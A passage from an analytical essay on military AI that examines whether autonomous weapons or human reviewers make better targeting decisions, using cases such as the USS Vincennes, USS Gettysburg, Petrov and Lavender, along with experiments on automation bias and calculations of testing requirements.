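Willingness to delegate also reflects the medic's own values, including bad ones. A medic who favours her own unit will be more willing to delegate to software that does the same. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. A model that puts a more badly injured soldier second because he started the fight breaks that rule, even if the medic would do the same. The wounded have no say in the medic's preferences, and two people with the same injuries could get different treatment because different medics had set up the software.

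The programme's approach has some merit where the medical facts leave two patients equal, because accuracy can't decide between them and somebody's priorities must. Software that follows the priorities of the person responsible at least makes a choice she can defend as her own. But the medic also needs to know whether the software noticed internal bleeding, which an alignment score doesn't measure. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) states the aim as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The trials measure whether people are willing to trust the software. To show that this trust isn't foolish, researchers would also need error rates on cases that have a right answer.

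### Heller's case for the machine

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that machines will in time obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He starts from the standard, accepted by most of his opponents, that a weapon must comply at least as well as a competent soldier. He then argues that the law seldom requires anyone to read minds. An enemy soldier is a lawful target because he wears the uniform and stops being one when he drops his weapon and raises his hands, whatever he intends, and a camera can detect both signs.

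Some cases do require understanding. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller accepts that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, a person is better equipped than a machine to recognise that the children are playing. But he adds that the soldier may well shoot if he is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has just lost a friend and can hear fighting all around him. Heller argues that opponents of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal person who does not exist.

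He supports this with decades of psychological research. In one study, trained naval air-defence officers judged the threat from aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios on a simulated ship. They neglected base rates and the reliability of their sources, and they remembered more of the evidence that fitted their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. In another study, operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged the same facts differently depending on the order in which they received them. Military cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress more often mistook tools for guns. Training has done little to remove such biases, especially in combat.

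Like Santoro, Heller therefore wants people to make the main decisions before the battle. They would choose a lawful target and certify that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could. He thinks the duty to take precautions would oblige a state to use the weapon if it would also harm fewer civilians. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. If that is roughly right, better recognition could save more lives than greater compassion, because a soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter sees no reason to show mercy.

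The argument for machines is weakest where it compares them with people. Heller objects that his opponents imagine an ideal soldier, but he compares real soldiers with machines that nobody has built yet. He admits that current machines lack common sense and have difficulty assessing military advantage, so his conclusion is a forecast. The psychological research shows that people make mistakes, but no machine judged the 18-minute scenarios given to the naval officers, so the study is not evidence that a machine would have made fewer. Software may also learn human prejudices from pictures that people labelled.

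Heller's account of surrender leaves out soldiers who are unconscious or too badly wounded to raise their hands. They are also protected, but there is no standard signal to identify them. An enemy can also fake a surrender. Heller replies that fake surrenders must often fool people, or armies would have given them up long ago. But they could still fool machines more often than people, and a trick that fools one machine will probably fool every copy of it.

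Decisions made calmly in advance can still be wrong. The wrong label at Minab went uncorrected through several reviews before the war began. Heller also expects a machine to wait longer before firing because it has no fear of death. It will wait only if its owner allows it to, and a commander with soldiers nearby may set it to fire early to protect them.

His argument is most persuasive for weapons that attack tanks or uniformed troops far from civilians, because the decision then depends mostly on recognizing the target. It is much less persuasive in a town, where he expects machines to have difficulty judging proportionality for some time. He answers that soldiers are bad at this too, which may be true, but that is a reason to measure how well both do it.

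### USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

Whether a machine appears to decide better than a person depends on the data used to compare them. In July 1988, for example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system showed that the airliner was climbing, but according to Heller, the operators ignored this and believed that it was descending.

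The crew had correct information and misread it, which supports Heller's view of people under stress. But the machine would not necessarily have decided correctly. Aegis had measured the aircraft's height, but the crew had not set it to decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the outcome would have depended on the rules the crew had loaded. With a rule to fire at fast objects below 30 metres, Aegis would have ignored a climbing airliner, but with a rule to fire at any approaching aircraft that gave no friendly military reply, it might have shot the airliner down.

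In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier group, and people aboard the Gettysburg mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports.

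This time some of the information was missing. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had been faulty for weeks, and the network that shares positions between ships and jets had failed for about three hours earlier that night, according to Marine Corps Times (2025). The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so the two jets appeared as "unknown". The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the identification fault. It also reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reports. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

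Software that relied on the faulty identification system would probably have made the same mistake, since a jet that gives no friendly reply looks much like an enemy. The software might have done better if someone had entered the fault into it, because the record would have remained after a change of shift. It would also have needed the other evidence that the jets were friendly. An officer could have got that evidence by asking the carrier which aircraft were still in the air.

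Both accidents are famous because people failed, so they are a biased sample. Investigators write long reports about wrongful strikes but usually nothing about the times when a tired officer correctly held fire. The Navy could replay its recorded data to software and to fresh crews, withholding the outcomes from both. The test would have to include real attacks, because software that never fired would have spared both jets but might have lost the ship. There were plenty of attacks to include, since the Houthis had tried to engage Navy forces more than 200 times by the time of the accident.

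### Anthropic's claim about reliability

In February 2026, during Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). His assessment is notable because developers have often seen more of their own systems' failures than anyone else. He did not oppose such weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence.

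Amodei also said that without proper oversight these weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day. He gave no test results for the models or the troops. Heller would object that Amodei was describing troops at their best.

The claim went against the company's immediate interest. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reports that, by the time of the statement, the Pentagon had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to document how much they relied on Claude, a step towards barring its contractors from using the software. Amodei was therefore unlikely to be simply trying to sell more. But a reputation for caution is also worth money, and Anthropic, like any company, would not want its product blamed for a massacre.

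His claim also covers only general-purpose models like Claude as they stood in early 2026, and Anthropic has released newer ones since. It does not cover Phalanx, or a small program that only has to recognise a Shahed drone against the sky. The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use was not a claim that the models were reliable. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

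## What a person adds by approving

Software often proposes an attack that a person then approves or refuses, so armies seldom have to choose between a machine and a person deciding alone. This arrangement produces fewer mistakes than the software alone only if the person has information the software lacks, enough time to use it, and real power to refuse.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks, and 50 of them would hit the wrong target. A reviewer who catches 80% of those errors leaves 10 strikes on the wrong target, while one who catches 20% leaves 40. Both reviewers are "in the loop", and an outsider reading the rules couldn't tell them apart.

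Reviewers also refuse some attacks that would have been right. The table uses the same invented harm scores as before: 20 for a wrongful strike, 1 for missing a launcher on an ordinary day, and 40 for missing one when a city is at risk.

| Reviewer | Wrongful strikes | Right attacks refused | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost when a city is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
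| Catches 80% of errors, refuses 10% of right attacks | 10 | 95 | 295 | 4,000 |
| Catches 20% of errors, refuses 2% of right attacks | 40 | 19 | 819 | 1,560 |
| Refuses one proposal in five at random | 40 | 190 | 990 | 8,400 |

The careful reviewer reduces the total harm by 70% on an ordinary day. When a city is at risk, her 95 wrong refusals do far more harm than the 40 errors she prevents would have done, although a sensible reviewer would then refuse less readily. The reviewer who refuses at random still catches 20% of the errors, so an army that counts only the mistakes its reviewers stop can't tell whether they are checking or guessing. It could measure how often they stop mistakes and how often they refuse wrongly by mixing cases with known answers into their work.

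A reviewer can lose the power to refuse without any change in the rules. If approving takes one click, and refusing takes a written explanation to a superior who wants more strikes, reviewers will approve many doubtful strikes. A reviewer may also have nothing to add. For example, those who approved the strike at Minab appear to have relied on the same wrong database entry.

### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

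On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. It rated the warning highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

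Petrov's reasons came from outside the warning system. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and didn't trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. More time in front of the same screen would not have given him any of this. Engineers could have programmed the system to treat an attack of only five missiles as unlikely, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

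Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a 1983 missile warning as a false alarm, said later that he had never been sure. The case is famous partly because the warning was false. An officer with the same habit of doubt might dismiss a real nuclear missile attack, and nobody can measure how often this would happen, since there has never been one.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, and both American commitments date from the Biden administration.

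Petrov's job was to judge warnings before they reached the people with authority to launch. A promise that covers only the final decision would allow a machine to replace him, and a leader might then have a few minutes to act on a warning that no person had questioned. The 2022 wording protects his role better because it also covers the information behind the decision. But neither promise requires a second source of information or a minimum time to consider it.

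### Twenty seconds for each name

Lavender, the Israeli system used in Gaza, produces a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with it. According to an academic paper's summary of such reports, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

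The magazine's sources said they used those seconds mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that an earlier check of a sample had found that about 10% of the names were wrong. Confirming the person's sex would catch a woman on the list, since the fighters are men, but not a policeman or a man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the account is accurate, even a diligent officer could have caught few of the errors.

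The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions.

The army's denial is hard to reconcile with the NZ Herald's description of the percentage score. But the 20-second figure is in dispute. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. In that case, longer reviews might have changed little, because the names would still have met the commanders' standard. Records of how long each review took and what the reviewer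 looked at would help settle the matter, but the army has not released them.

### Experiments on following advice

The Lavender reports are the best-known example of concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves more weight.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person had five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers. Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice.

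Knowing a little about AI made people more likely to follow its advice. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. The evidence for the group with the most background is weak because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

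In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

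The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right during practice, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, the cadets in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%. These figures look too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, so the cadets together had about 524 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the same answer as the AI. Keeping a correct answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that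 people may keep their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, found aversion in a setting much closer to Lavender. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information closed the gap. He found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study.

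The comparison shows which source the participants preferred but doesn't show whether they refused the right strikes. They could have trusted software less than officers and still trusted both too much. According to another reader's summary on Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. A human approver brings such feelings to the decision along with any useful knowledge.

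People sometimes ignore the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of someone approaching friendly troops and had them decide whether to shoot with a simulated remote gun. Some clips had labels like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference. With only 81 cadets, the study could have missed a small effect, but the result makes sense because the cadets could see for themselves whether the person held a rifle or a camera. An officer looking at a name and a score can't check the machine that way.

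All these participants made a handful of decisions, mostly about invented situations. A wartime reviewer may see hundreds of proposals a day from a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. If 19 proposals out of 20 are good, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Reviewers may therefore be less vigilant at work than participants were in the aircraft test, where the advice was wrong about half the time.

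### When the pair does worse

If the software is better than the person, adding the person can lower accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

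The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

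Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they judge when to overrule the machine.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, across 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are less certain than usual. The earlier analysis, done by hand on almost entirely different studies, found the same overall pattern, which gives some reason to trust it.

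These averages don't transfer directly to approving attacks. In most of the experiments the person could change the answer in either direction, but an approver can usually only say no. She cannot add a launcher that the software missed, so she can reduce wrongful strikes but not missed threats. A commander who considers wrongful strikes much worse than missed threats might therefore accept lower overall accuracy.

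Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did separate parts of a task. Few experiments in the first analysis had tried this, and the better results in the second may reflect other differences between studies. But the finding suggests that if software recognises launchers better than an officer does, she should spend her time on other work. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting practice already has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether it should. Correctly identifying the launcher doesn't answer the policy adviser's question, which may depend on an ally's reaction or a local community's cooperation.

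### Choosing the cases a person sees

An army could have the software act alone on clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a person, a practice called deferral. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published the basic rule, which is that the software should defer when the expected harm from its error is greater than the burden of a review.

On the ordinary road, where a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 20 and a missed launcher as a loss of 1, suppose a review adds a loss of 0.1 in time and delay. If the software gives a vehicle a 97% chance of being a launcher, attacking has an expected loss of 3% of 20, or 0.6. That is more than the loss from a review, so a person should check. At 99.8% the expected loss from attacking is only 0.04, and the rule lets the drone attack. At 5% the drone should hold fire without a review, because the expected loss from missing a launcher is 0.05. The software should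 defer to a person between 10% and 99.5%. If reviewers are busy and each review adds a loss of 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 97.5%.

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. The Air Force's target recogniser, which reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time, would have kept many cases that it should have passed to a reviewer. In this simple form, the rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right.

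In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed a newer method, learning to defer, that removes that assumption. Engineers train the system on past cases that include both the correct answer and what a person decided. The system learns which kinds of cases the person tends to judge better, and defers only on those. Suppose the software correctly identifies 80% of covered lorries and 90% of farm machines, while the reviewer correctly identifies 70% and 99%. A rule based only on the software's confidence would send her the covered lorries first, and errors on them would rise from 20% to 30%. Learning to defer would send her the farm machines, and errors on those would fall from 10% to 1%.

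Armies rarely have such complete records. Reviewers also differ from one another and get tired, so a system trained on rested analysts may defer to exhausted ones. Neither method reliably catches mistakes the software makes with high confidence, because a person never sees those cases. To detect such mistakes, reviewers would also have to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

### A controller for human checks

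In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose a different way to allocate human attention. A controller would decide for each target how many steps of the targeting process a person must verify, based on the software's confidence in the target and the risk tolerance the commander sets on a dial.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories:

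1. The commander sets her risk tolerance at 33 out of 100, which counts as half "low" and half "moderate". The software's confidence is 66, half "moderate" and half "high".
2. These values combine in four ways, and each combination activates a rule with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. For example, moderate confidence with moderate tolerance calls for moderate human involvement.
3. Each rule has an output: 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If the four outputs were 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, their weighted average would be 0.5.
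4. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

At the maximum level of human involvement, a person verifies the output of every step. At the moderate level, a person steps in if the software's confidence or its assessment of the risk to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict test. At the minimum level, software does everything up to the last step. An officer makes the final decision to fire at every level, so the controller never creates an autonomous weapon.

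The gradual categories keep oversight from jumping suddenly when confidence changes by one point. But a setting of 33 does not correspond to a fixed risk of wrongful strikes or missed threats, and the basic design does not account for how good or busy the reviewers are. Lowrance and colleagues had not tested the design, and suggest experiments as the next step.

An officer who can only refuse attacks cannot directly cause a wrongful strike, but her presence can encourage others to send her worse proposals. Some argue that a commander can accept more risk in the earlier steps because this officer is there as a failsafe, but doing so could increase wrongful strikes. Suppose a force relaxes its earlier checks and the share of wrong proposals rises from 5% to 10%. If the officer catches 20% of the errors, 8% of the proposals would still become wrongful strikes, compared with 5% if the force had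 kept its earlier checks and had no final officer.

### How many reviewers it takes

Human review is also limited by reviewers' time, however good the interface is. If 1,000 targets need 30 minutes each, reviewing them takes 500 hours of work. Finishing in a day requires about 21 people on duty at all times, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If an analyst and a lawyer each need 30 minutes per target, the hours and the staff both double.

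With 15 people at work at any time, the force can review 720 targets a day, and the queue grows by 280 daily. To keep up, the reviewers would have to cut each review to less than 22 minutes. Targets may also arrive together. Lowrance and colleagues note that satellites and software could produce thousands of possible targets within seconds. If 1,000 arrived at once, even 21 reviewers would need a full day to review them, and by then many mobile launchers would have moved.

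Lavender's reported numbers show why shortening the reviews is tempting. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, which 21 people could finish in under ten hours. At 30 minutes each, it takes 18,500 hours, or about 37 days for the same 21 people working around the clock.

Software that speeds up targeting often reduces the staff too. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if those 20 people reviewed targets 24 hours a day, they could not spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets a day.

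A force can add reviewers, or let an overloaded headquarters pass cases to another, as Lowrance and colleagues suggest. War on the Rocks suggests using AI to help reviewers, for example by arguing against each proposed strike or pointing out an ally's likely objections. This could make a short review more useful, provided the reviewer has time to read the objections and the AI doesn't rely on the same faulty data as the system that proposed the strike. Otherwise the force has to propose fewer targets or admit that it approves some without really reviewing them.

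### Blame and the approver

After a wrongful strike, the person who approved it is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

A person is normally to blame for a particular mistake only if they could have known about it and prevented it. An officer with 20 seconds and a score cannot tell a policeman from a militant. The commander who set that pace and the officials who accepted the system's error rate could have known that she would miss such mistakes, so they deserve most of the blame. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following the army's procedures, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with an operator's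 bias.

But an approver who knows she can't judge a target and still certifies that she has verified it is responsible for the false assurance. How responsible she is depends on what she could have done instead, since a junior officer may be punished for refusing. Excusing every approver would also risk encouraging the "moral buffering" that Dobos and colleagues describe, in which people feel less guilt because they can share the blame with a machine, and may therefore take less care.

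Some people would keep human approval even if it did not improve accuracy. Some of them think an attack is permissible only if a moral agent makes the decision to kill. Approval can also preserve skill, although one that takes 20 seconds probably gives very little practice. Dobos and colleagues discuss the worry that soldiers who stop making hard moral decisions will lose the ability to make them, and will be unable to take over when the software fails.

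Shereshevsky makes a more practical argument, developed with Yuval Shany. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. In his illustration, people might identify 100 lawful targets a year, and an AI system 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if every strike were lawful and correctly aimed, the total destruction could be far greater than before. A half-hour review limits the number of attacks even if the reviewer never finds a mistake.

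The obvious objection to using delay as a restraint is that it holds up an urgent strike on a launcher as much as a marginal one on a low-ranking fighter. Shereshevsky himself suggests more direct limits, such as presuming that a strike proposed with AI is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allowing such strikes only against important targets. He admits that important targets would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by moving its forces closer to civilians.

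If an approval is supposed to make someone answerable, the approver needs a way to say that she can't judge. If her screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", she has to record a judgement she hasn't made. A third option, "unable to assess", with a space to note what is missing, would send the case back for more information or up to a commander. If that commander ordered the strike, the record would show who decided and what that person knew.

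## Setting limits, testing, and withdrawing permission

A commander who releases the launcher-hunting drone for two hours permits every attack it may make in that time, before its software has flagged any vehicle. She is judging a whole class of situations, such as vehicles of this kind on these roads in daylight. One correct identification last week is little evidence about the rest of the class. She needs to know how often the software is right across the whole class, including in conditions it will rarely meet.

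### Operating limits

Operating limits restrict where and when a machine may attack, which types of target it may attack, and how many attacks it may make. A commander can also forbid attacks where civilians are present. Each limit narrows the class of permitted attacks, so there is less to find out before launch.

| Limit | What it makes unnecessary to know | What the commander must still know |
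|---|---|---|
| Area: one valley road | How the software performs on other terrain | How common launchers are on this road, and whether the drone can tell where it is |
| Duration: 20 minutes | How traffic changes between day and night | What could change in 20 minutes |
| Target type: only launchers with a raised missile | How to tell a covered launcher from a covered lorry | Whether anything civilian, such as a crane, looks similar |
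| Number of attacks: one | How errors add up over a patrol | How likely this one attack is to be wrong |
| Civilians: no attack with people within 300 metres | Most of what a blast would do to bystanders | Whether the sensors can detect people indoors or under trees |

How long a permission lasts matters because the information behind it goes out of date. Suppose a scout confirms that a track is empty of civilians, and civilian vehicles turn onto it at random, about once every two hours on average. The chance that one has arrived is 8% after ten minutes and 86% after four hours, so the scout's report is good support for a short permission but almost none for a long one.

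A cap on attacks limits the damage from an undiscovered software fault, though it doesn't make any single attack more likely to be right. It is most useful when many machines run the same software.

Limits also have drawbacks. A drone that may attack only raised missiles cannot attack a launcher until it is about to fire. A limit also works only if the machine can detect when it has reached the limit. An area limit depends on navigation, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite signals. If the drone's position estimate is wrong by three kilometres, it may be over a village while its software still places it over the valley.

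### When the radio link fails

Suppose an operator has watched a launcher on live video and chosen it as a target, but jamming cuts the link while the drone is on its way. The drone can no longer receive instructions, so its orders must already determine whether it continues to that launcher, searches for another, or returns.

To continue, the drone has to keep track of the same vehicle. Suppose the operator was 99% sure of her identification, and the tracker has a 1% chance of switching to another vehicle in each ten-second interval. After 30 seconds, the chance that the drone is still heading for a launcher is 96%, which meets the 95% threshold for an ordinary road. After a minute it is 93%, which is too low. The orders could let the drone continue for 30 seconds and then make it break off. This calculation leaves out the chance that a bus pulls up beside the launcher, so the drone would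 also need a way to detect new arrivals, or would have to be used on a stretch of road where they are unlikely.

Searching for another launcher requires far more information, because the operator judged only the first vehicle. The commander would need the classifier's error rates in that area, the share of launchers among the vehicles there, and a way to judge the harm to people nearby. On her road, a new vehicle flagged once has only a 28% chance of being a launcher. The enemy also operates the jammer, so if the drone starts searching when it loses its link, the enemy can choose where it becomes an autonomous weapon.

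A drone that returns needs no information about targets, but it must navigate without satellites and land safely with a live warhead, and the enemy may follow it back to its crew. Many small attack drones can't return at all, so their orders must specify a safe place to crash and a way to disarm the warhead.

Breaking off also lets the launcher escape. If the launcher could be about to fire on a city, the threshold falls to 33%, and on these figures the drone could continue towards the chosen vehicle for about 18 minutes. A new vehicle flagged once would still fall below the threshold. ARI calls jammed links the strongest operational case for autonomy, but says they also carry the highest risk of unintended attacks, because no one can recall the weapon.

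In most of the publicly documented uses of drone guidance software in Ukraine, a person chooses the target. The operator marks it on a screen, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often strongest. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, CSIS, 2025) puts the success rate at 10–20% under manual control and around 70–80% with autonomous navigation. At those rates, a hit takes five to ten drones on average without the software and fewer than two with it. These are rough ranges, not results from a controlled trial. They measure whether the drone reached its target, so they are not evidence that software would choose targets well.

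In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close by in lorries. The service said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. Airfields with parked bombers were unusually favourable places to rely on AI, because almost any large aircraft there was a lawful target and few civilians were nearby.

Ukraine's self-guiding interceptor also leaves the choice of target to an operator. If investigators are right, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no link to an operator. There seems to be no credible public success rate for drones that search for their own targets. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, a press release from September 2026, invites up to 12 firms to build models that could keep swarms working when communications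 degrade or satellite navigation fails. The firms will have access to a Ukrainian database of more than 6 million detections of objects such as tanks and Shahed drones. These detections are valuable for training models, but they are not tests of the finished weapon, and the ministry gives no success rates.

### How many trials are enough

Trials can show how often a system fails. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, engineers look for the p at which such a record would be only 5% likely:

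(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to p = 3/n. So, with 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is under 1 in 1,000. Here 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 trials without a failure at most about 5% of the time.

If one trial fails, engineers need about 475 trials in total, instead of 300, to support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%. They can't fix the fault and discard the failed trial, because the repaired software is a different system and its other answers may have changed.

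The commander's threshold determines how many trials the drone needs. On her road, the software correctly flags 19 launchers in every 1,000 vehicles. For 95% of the flagged vehicles to be launchers, it can wrongly flag only about one of the 980 others. To show that the false-alarm rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000, the commander needs roughly 3,000 trials on vehicles that are not launchers, with no false alarms. Checking that the software misses few launchers requires separate trials with launchers.

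The trials must also be independent. Three thousand video frames of the same 30 lorries provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which support only "under 10%". The trials must cover the class too. If 2,900 of them took place by day and 100 at night, the night-time record supports only "under 3%". Three kinds of terrain, day and night, and wet and dry weather make 12 combinations, and testing each to 1 in 1,000 takes 36,000 trials. A commander who permits attacks only on one kind of terrain, by day and in dry weather, needs 3,000.

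Engineers can often use results from one condition to predict performance in others, so they may not need 3,000 trials in each. But this relies on an assumption about how the software works, and that assumption failed badly for the Air Force's target recogniser when the sensor and angle changed.

### Simulation and software updates

If a simulator runs 100,000 trials overnight and none fails, the failure rate inside the simulator is probably below 0.003%. Suppose, though, that 2% of real encounters involve something the simulator's designers left out, such as low sun on a wet tarpaulin. The trials provide no evidence about those encounters, so the real failure rate could be as high as 2%, and another million trials would not lower that limit. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that simulation and formal methods can assess AI systems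 only partially, and that in practice the battlefield has become a testing ground.

Simulation is still useful for finding failures, since a fault that appears there may well be real. Engineers can also use real trials to check the simulator. If it accurately predicts the results of 200 flights that its designers had not seen, engineers have more reason to trust its other predictions, at least for similar flights.

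Frequent software updates also make it hard to test any one version enough. A test range that can run 50 independent trials a day needs 60 days to run 3,000. A supplier that changes the software every two weeks will have replaced it four times by then, and no version will have gone through more than 700 trials. Engineers can run each new version on recordings of earlier trials, which catches many new faults. But once they have adjusted the software to do well on those recordings, a good score no longer shows how it would do on new cases.

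An armed force could freeze the part of the software that selects targets and let engineers update the rest, if the two are separate enough. But it would then fall behind an enemy that changes its decoys every week. For more flexibility, the force could let engineers update the targeting software too, reduce the drone's permission after each update, perhaps to attacks that a person approves, and restore it as trials accumulate.

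ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard document would list the assessments the developer performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The document would give a commander much of what she needs to set limits, if it identifies the software version it covers.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American system that fires at missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

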